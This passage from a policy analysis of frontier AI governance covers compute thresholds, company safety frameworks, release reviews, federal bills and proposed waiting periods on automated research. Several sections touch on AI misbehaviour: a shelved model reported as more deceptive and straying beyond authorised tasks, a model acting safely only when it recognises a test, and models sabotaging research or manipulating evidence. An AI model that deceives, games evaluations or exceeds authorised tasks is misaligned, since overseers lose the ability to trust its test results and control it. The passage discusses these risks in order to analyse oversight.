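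Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, replied in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds governments had adopted were short-sighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Small models also keep overtaking large ones. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, an open model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the standard formula, Llama 3 8B used about a fifth as much training compute (7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP against 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>). Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

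Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy, so the disagreement is largely about which filtering errors are acceptable. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to send a notice and perhaps run some unnecessary tests, while a dangerous model below it may get no scrutiny from outside the company. Hooker's examples are therefore most troubling when they involve models below the threshold.

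Legislators have mostly used thresholds in the way Heim and Koessler proposed. Crossing the EU's threshold creates a presumption that a developer can rebut, and the state laws mainly require disclosure. But technical change has supported Hooker's argument. Reasoning models arrived two months after her essay, and Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. Caputo warned in early 2025 that nearly every major regulation assumed that larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress. The Commission's guidelines, published that July, partly address this by counting computation done after pretraining.

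### How efficiency erodes a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold also loses its meaning as training methods improve. If efficiency grows by a factor *a* each year, a capability that needs *C*<sub>0</sub> today will need *C*<sub>0</sub>/*a*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. Genewein and colleagues put *a* at about three. A capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would then need 10<sup>26</sup>/3<sup>4</sup>, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, in four years. The result depends heavily on the rate:

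| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | After four years | Time until it needs less than 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.4 years |

At the threefold rate, a model just above California's compute threshold for frontier models today could be matched in two years by one just above the EU's threshold, and soon after by one trained with too little compute to count anywhere. With hardware also improving, matching a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $240,000 in four years. The threefold rate is an average, though, and the compute needed for some abilities may fall more slowly. Some of the gain also comes from training small models on the outputs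 of larger ones, which requires access to a larger model.

To keep covering the same capability, a legislature would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year. In Europe, however, France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* that tens of models would probably pass 10<sup>25</sup> within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

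The EU's compute threshold now covers many models that are well behind the frontier, and it will soon miss models as capable as those that worried legislators when they chose it. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

### Capability gains the count misses

Some improvements do not appear in training compute. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls these "non-model gains" and describes three main kinds. A user can give a model more inference compute, build better software around it, or combine it with something its developer never had, such as classified data.

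More inference compute can make a small model perform like a larger one. In one study that Goemans and colleagues cite, Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it combined and refined many of its own attempts at a problem. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives roughly 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training compute for this model, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold.

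Legislators could not fix this by adding inference to the total. The total would then measure how popular a model is, and regulators could learn almost nothing from it about what a determined user can get out of the model. A model that uses 400 billion parameters on each token needs about 8 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations to generate one. Ten million tokens of reasoning on a single hard problem would take 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, less than a millionth of 10<sup>25</sup>. But a popular service that generated ten trillion tokens a day with the same model would pass 10<sup>25</sup> in about 30 hours, mostly on routine requests.

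The software around a model, often called a scaffold, lets it use tools, keep notes and divide work among copies of itself. Google's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for a spying campaign. Goemans and colleagues point out that a scaffold costs little compared with pretraining, and that anyone can copy it once its design is known. Specialised data can matter even more. They cite research in which such datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

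The law does count compute used for reinforcement learning. California names it explicitly, and the Commission counts any compute that directly changes the parameters. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more capability than one used for pretraining, and a threshold counts them equally. A model could therefore improve as much as OpenAI's did between GPT-4o and o3 with a modest change in the count.

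Distillation leaves the widest gap. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, then uses it to teach a smaller one with another 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The small model may keep much of the large one's ability. In the EU, the company must count the compute that generated private training data, but not the compute that trained the large model, so the small model falls under the threshold. The Commission could still designate it. The states can't, and they require transparency reports only for frontier models and substantially modified versions of them, so the company might release the small model without a report. New York's original clause would have covered the small model if the distillation cost enough.

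Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that a scaffold or more inference compute can improve a weak model only so far. Big Sleep and most other striking examples used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues agree that training still matters, and they want other kinds of oversight to supplement model-based rules, not replace them. But as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability by adding scaffolding or inference compute to a model that no threshold covers.

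### Fixed and relative thresholds

A threshold could instead follow the frontier. It might cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far, for example. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning compared the two approaches in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecasting how many models each would catch:

| Threshold | Models covered |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 103 to 306 in total by the end of 2028 |
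| Fixed at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 45 to 148 in total by the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 |

The ranges for the fixed thresholds are 90% confidence intervals, while the last row gives median forecasts. The number of new models above a fixed threshold also grows every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a similar projection, in which the number of models above 10<sup>26</sup> grows from a handful now to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator that examines each model closely could plan for 15 a year, but would struggle if the number kept rising.

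A relative threshold keeps the workload stable, but it rises while the compute needed for any given capability falls. Suppose the largest run today uses 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which puts the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. If spending keeps growing and hardware keeps improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues give, the largest run will grow 3.75-fold a year, and in four years the threshold will be about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. By then, a model as capable as one that just meets today's threshold would need 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 16,000 times less than the new threshold. If today's frontier models can help someone build a weapon, a relative threshold would stop covering models that capable just as many more people became able to train them.

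Relative thresholds are also harder to apply. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether a company can tell before training that it will be covered, and whether outsiders can check. A developer cannot know in advance how large its rivals' next runs will be, and companies often keep those figures secret. One huge run could also release every other company from its duties, although their models would be no safer than before.

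Whether a relative or a fixed threshold is better depends on the danger. If regulators mainly fear unknown abilities in the newest models, a relative threshold keeps their attention on those models. If they fear that a known ability will spread, they need a fixed threshold that they lower over time, and they have to accept that it will cover a growing number of models. A government worried about both could use a relative threshold for intensive testing and a low fixed one for simple registration.

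### Tests based on the company

Regulators could also choose which companies to oversee instead of which models. Goemans and colleagues call this entity governance. A company's duties would cover its safety staff, decision-making and internal controls, and would apply to whatever it builds. The company could not avoid these duties by distilling a model or using more compute for inference. This approach would also suit a process in which each model helps build the next, because the regulator would oversee the company's whole development programme.

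The state laws use company tests in a more limited way. A company must have trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> and have more than $500 million in revenue, so the revenue test only narrows the group that meets the compute threshold. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose largest training run is 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> is outside all three laws.

Revenue is also a poor guide to which developers are at the frontier. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a very capable model and sell nothing. The test lags too, because it uses the previous calendar year's revenue. If a company's revenue grew from $100 million in 2026 to $800 million in 2027, it would not count as large until January 2028. The original RAISE Act avoided both problems by covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends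 the RAISE Act*, switching to revenue left fewer companies with the heavier duties.

Spending on AI development is a closer measure. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, kept the 10<sup>26</sup> test but sorted companies above it largely by spending. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes tiers that include affiliates' spending and look back over 36 months, so a company could not drop out by splitting itself up or spending less for one year. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, gives the lower tier as $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending. The top tier would have covered roughly five companies. A laboratory with no revenue would still have fallen outside both tiers, and companies would have had some freedom to decide which costs to label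 as AI development.

Goemans and colleagues warn that company tests work badly for open-weight models and that oversight of a company's procedures can turn into paperwork. Strict entry requirements could also protect the largest companies from competition. Like a relative compute threshold, a spending test does not cover a small group that cheaply reproduces last year's frontier models.

Many of these gaps come from requiring a company to meet both tests. A law could instead cover any company that trains a model above the threshold or spends more than a set amount on AI development. That would cover the well-funded laboratory without customers and the large company that stays just under 10<sup>26</sup>. A regulator would still have to choose which of a covered company's many models to examine first, and training compute would remain an easy way to choose.

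## Review before training, internal use and release

A threshold can identify a model for closer attention, but someone must then examine the evidence and decide whether work on the model may continue. Under staged review, development may pass a set point only after that examination. The strength of such a rule depends heavily on whether development continues or waits by default while the reviewer is deciding. A slow reviewer has no effect on development that continues, but can delay a safe model for months if development has to wait. AI companies still review their own models at most of these points.

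### If-then commitments and safety cases

A frontier safety framework consists largely of if-then commitments. If a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the company promises to have certain safeguards in place before going further. METR proposed the first policies of this kind, as OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains a typical example. The condition is that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic effects. The promised safeguards include classifiers (programs that block dangerous exchanges), a continuing search for ways around them, and protection against theft of the model.

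With an if-then commitment, a company can promise to act without predicting when it will have to. But it must be able to tell when a model meets the condition, and it must know which safeguards would be enough. Anthropic now says it cannot specify either in much detail for future models. It asks for a strong argument that the risk is low instead of a fixed list of controls.

The usual form for such an argument is a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) ties each safety case to the setting in which the system will operate, and points out that aviation and nuclear companies already write them. Suppose the main claim is that a model will not sabotage the company's own research. At first the developer may be able to show that the model cannot sabotage the research unnoticed. When that is no longer true, the developer needs other evidence, such as evidence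 that the model cannot reach critical systems, that monitors would catch sabotage, or that the model has no tendency to deceive.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case's argument to a given context. A safety case for running a model in a sealed test environment does not cover connecting the same model to the internet.

The developer must also show that its safeguards do not share a weakness. Suppose a harmful act has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If a single flaw also disables all three in 2% of cases, they fail together about 2.1% of the time, more than 20 times as often. This risk is realistic because companies use AI models to monitor other AI models, and models trained in similar ways may miss the same problems.

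OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

### Points at which development could wait

Before a large training run there is no model to test, so a developer can offer only forecasts from smaller models, the planned compute and a security plan. In the EU, a developer that expects to pass the compute threshold must notify the Commission but does not have to wait for a reply. In the United States, developers generally need no one's permission. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and it is still working on the framework that would make this a rule.

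A company can also stop a run that has already begun. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained smaller models to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI reported in September that it had restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It has an unusually strict default for smaller pieces of work. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't.

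Internal deployment has weaker controls. When Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. It can keep using the model in the meantime. Its next regular report must explain how the company made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment. But the processes in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, apply to internal models only "in some cases".

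Companies have the most evidence about a model just before release, and they can release it in steps. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and that paying ChatGPT customers would get it within days. OpenAI kept the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

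After release, developers decide for themselves which changes are large enough to need another review. Anthropic publishes a new analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Its 2024 policy used more measurable triggers, either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining. The time limit had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed its staff to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones.

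### The three companies' frameworks

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table compares its version of September 2025 with Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
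| Rule for release | The company explains whether the benefits justify the risks | A model at the "High" level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks | A company body must find the safety case adequate |
| Rule before release | An analysis within 30 days for riskier internal models | A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development | A safety case for large-scale internal use at advanced AI research levels |
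| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |

On paper, OpenAI has the clearest rule for the period before release. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. However, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not specified what those safeguards would be.

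OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Because of this doubt, OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra models and kept a significant number of workloads paused until they met the new standard. It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. Twenty-seven days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had designated as Critical for cybersecurity.

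In its 2023 policy, OpenAI promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI replaced that rule in April 2025, when it also said it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The old and new labels are not directly comparable, because the old ones were based on the risk remaining after safeguards, while the new ones are based on what a model can do. Even so, a reader of the 2023 policy would hardly have expected OpenAI to release a Critical model less than three years later.

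### How Anthropic's commitment to stop changed

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, covered training as well as release. PC Gamer quotes a clause that "requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. The company revised the details several times but kept the commitment for more than two years. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described it as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

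The revisions made the policy more flexible. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced tests named in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also removed a required sixfold safety margin in effective compute, because its tests could not measure the margin reliably. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below.

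The thresholds also became harder to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an important threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 of the policy, published two weeks later, dropped the general commitment to stop.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it puts the strongest safety standards in the second group. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a model that has crossed its threshold for automated research, or will soon:

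- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. This exception could matter soon, since Anthropic told investors in November that it might be about to reach the threshold. OpenAI and Google are close enough that Anthropic would struggle to show a clear lead.

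Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do research on the best models. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had always reserved the right to change it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals made none.

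*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the company's old policy as requiring safeguards that would keep risk at an acceptable level. Under the new policy, Anthropic may go ahead with a model that adds little to the risk its rivals already create. If that comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The company must also say publicly when it considers a model's own risks significant.

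Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless. Anthropic can still choose to stop, as its policy has explicitly stated since April. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition depends on the views of the company's leaders, and no test result would trigger it.

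### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest public case of a release review stopping a frontier model came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

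The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can produce a result its leaders don't want, and that the leaders will sometimes act on it. Suppose an outsider thought it equally likely that the company's review catches 90% of unsafe models or only 30%. Seeing it catch one should raise the outsider's probability of the 90% rate from 50% to 75%, but the outsider still would not know how many unsafe models have passed.

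OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the company fixed the causes of the failure, the review worked as intended. But a developer that keeps revising a model until it passes can get an unsafe one through by luck. If a test misses an unsafe model 20% of the time, and the developer submits five unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. The chance is higher if the developer trains the model on problems like those in the test. Outsiders could more easily tell a real fix from a lucky pass if OpenAI published the pass mark in advance, disclosed every failed attempt and tested the successor on new tasks.

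Because GPT-6.2 arrived so soon, shelving its predecessor probably delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than years. A review process that can delay a model by a month might still fail to stop one on which the company's future depends. Deciding not to sell a model also does not by itself prevent employees from using it in research.

### Publication duties in the states and the EU

State laws have turned parts of this private system into legal duties. In California, large frontier developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish. Before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have adopted similar duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on publishing such frameworks, despite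 the federal government's earlier opposition to state regulation.

None of these laws requires a developer to wait for approval. A California developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A change like Anthropic's would therefore be lawful if the company explained it.

A company's best-known safety document may not be the one with legal force. Anthropic handles California's requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the new laws, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. A company that broke one of these extra promises would damage its reputation but would not necessarily break the law.

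The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to a formal review. A company that signs it must decide in advance what level of systemic risk it will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. The company normally sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on the market, and updates the report if its reasons for considering the model safe no longer hold. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show that it meets the AI Act's duties in another way. Companies do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, but the Commission can later restrict the model or order its withdrawal.

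### Federal review without a licensing law

The US government moved towards prior review after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Bullock (2026) recalls in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration had previously spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI. In June an executive order set out a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

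On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article from October 2026, treats the result as licensing in practice. Anthropic's loss of its best products for 19 days gives other companies good reason to cooperate voluntarily.

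Officials can act much faster under this arrangement than through a new law. But a company cannot easily prepare for a review without knowing its standards, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat companies equally. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

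Congress has three main proposals for giving federal review a legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Point of review | Who tests | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Rep. Trahan | Evaluations of advanced models, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model |
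| MONITOR Act, Sen. Schiff | Before release | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that a release would need |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release and order an emergency halt |

The MONITOR Act has the clearest default, because an advanced model could not go on the market until the government approved it. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in development by covering internal deployment, and it could limit how fast a company's capabilities grow.

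Of the three bills, the FRONTIER Act has changed most. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Representative Jay Obernolte, announced the first version in July, with sponsors from both parties. That version would have let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment, but it would also have overridden new state laws on several subjects, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally supported it. The SAFE AI Act is now the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

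The SAFE AI Act would give the government the power to order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed. The government would therefore have this power well before it had a regular process for deciding when to use it. If METR's recent trend continued, AI agents' time horizon would grow more than 30-fold in those 18 months.

A review law also needs enough reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that such a requirement would constrain companies only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, had the staff and tools to keep up. Suppose five companies each submit a model every two months and a team needs six weeks to review one. Reviewing those 30 models a year would take about three and a half teams working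 full time. With only one team, more than 20 models a year would either be released unreviewed or join a growing queue, depending on whether the law let companies release models still awaiting review. The institute suggests that with about five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

### Limits of review

Tests can prove that a model has an ability far more easily than they can prove that it lacks one. The Centre for Future Generations' *Unexpected capabilities* gives the example of a model that does not lie in any of 100 tests. Even if the tests perfectly represented real use, the true rate of lying could be almost 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or nearly 30,000 lies in a million conversations. Testers may also fail to draw out what a model can do. In a review of its first year under the policy,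 Anthropic found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought the resulting risk was low.

More tests would narrow the range, but they would not help much if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly on those. Testers will see it misbehave on 1% of tests. If a later model misbehaves just as often in real use but recognises 98% of tests, testers will see it misbehave on only 0.1% of them, and it will appear ten times safer.

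Companies have partial answers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes supplementing fixed tests with simulated deployment, monitoring during training and real use, and auditors who search for hidden problems. Anthropic wants safety cases for the most capable systems to address the possibility that AI has manipulated much of the evidence. These methods make it harder for a model to pass by behaving well only in tests, but nobody can yet measure how much misbehaviour they miss. A reviewer can therefore require a wider margin of safety or allow only limited use at first.

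Review at release also comes too late if the model has already helped to build its successor. The SAFE AI Act would therefore require review before internal deployment. That might slow ordinary research considerably, since developers try out many versions of a model and few are dangerous. A narrower rule could cover only models that will do research without close supervision. Anthropic's policy already requires its risk reports to cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

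Critics also worry that approval rules protect incumbents. A $5 million review would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but 10% if it earns $50 million. Delay may hurt a newcomer more than the fee does, because an established company can keep selling its older models while it waits. Lawmakers can exempt small companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. A deadline for the reviewer would help newcomers without exempting dangerous models, although an overworked agency might then approve models it had barely examined.

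Approval could also make a company less careful if it protected the company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei opposes such protection, and agrees with him. Under Amodei's proposal, a company that complied with every AI law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. It would therefore have a reason to act on warning signs that the reviewer had missed.

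## Limits on the speed of development

Under staged review, a company can advance as fast as it likes if its models keep passing. Other proposals would slow every frontier developer, whether or not a reviewer has found anything wrong. Supporters call this "pacing the frontier", which is also the title of an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026. In a passage quoted by Lifland and colleagues, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask for a particular speed.

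### Amodei's two essays

Amodei endorsed a slowdown in September and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents that is more capable but no worse behaved could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

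Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study those behaviours. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend the time on alignment. He proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

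In November Amodei outlined a law whose main new element is a waiting period (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). After training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants the wait to prevent full recursive self-improvement without banning the ordinary help that models already give researchers.

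Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported that Anthropic had delayed a training run. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, the company moved pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's files and improve alignment. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to the dozens already moved.

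Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long as the one his company has accepted. That is consistent with his view that a company acting alone falls behind its rivals. Parekh reports Amodei saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of a typical lead. But Amodei calls Anthropic's measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, and the company can end them at any time.

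### How much time a waiting period gains

A simple model shows how a wait slows the feedback between AI and AI research. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Let *C*(*t*) be the capability of the best model at time *t*. Suppose that AI does all the research and that progress is proportional to the capability of the models doing it. If companies must wait a time *w* before using a new model for research, then

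d*C*/d*t* = *kC*(*t* − *w*)

With no wait, capability doubles every *T*<sub>0</sub> = (ln 2)/*k*. With a wait, it settles into slower exponential growth with a doubling time *T* that satisfies

*T* = *T*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*w*/*T*</sup>

because the models doing the research are always *w*/*T* doublings behind the newest one.

| Wait | Doubling time if it would otherwise be 3 months | Doubling time if it would otherwise be 1 month |
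|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 60 days | 4.2 months | 2.0 months |
| 3 months | 4.7 months | 2.4 months |
| 9 months | 7.2 months | 4.3 months |

Growth continues however long the wait, and each extra month of waiting slows it less than the one before. A given wait matters more when progress is faster. Fourteen days adds about 10% to a doubling time of three months but 28% to a doubling time of one month. This supports Amodei's description of the waiting period as a "control rod" for automated research, since it would have little effect now and more if AI research began to accelerate out of control. These figures exaggerate the present effect, however, because people still direct much of the research and companies keep adding chips, and a wait slows neither.

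The AI Futures Project has a more detailed model of how AI research might speed up once AI does most of it. Lifland used it to estimate how long various measures would delay both AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

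| Measure | Automated AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

These are medians or single results from a model with wide uncertainty. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's plan would not gain the year or two he hoped for in September.

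Even those figures may be too high for the law as Amodei words it. Lifland assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. If the wait applies only to "significantly greater capabilities", a company could avoid it by making many small improvements.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading the November essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic's models will take six more generations to reach a critical level, so six waits of 14 days would total 84 days at most.

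A waiting period also gives testers time to examine a model before it can tamper with the training of its successor, a benefit that these estimates of delay leave out. Partly for this reason, Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Anthropic's fourteen-day wait leaves little time for such testing, since METR needs one to two weeks for its time-horizon tests alone. Lifland still thinks the wait is worth having, partly because Anthropic will learn how to operate one.

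### Caps on research compute

Governments could also limit how much computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. The AI Futures Project's August plan would do this indirectly, by requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety work. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including capability research. Regulators would measure capabilities and adjust the two minimums if progress was still too fast or slower than necessary.

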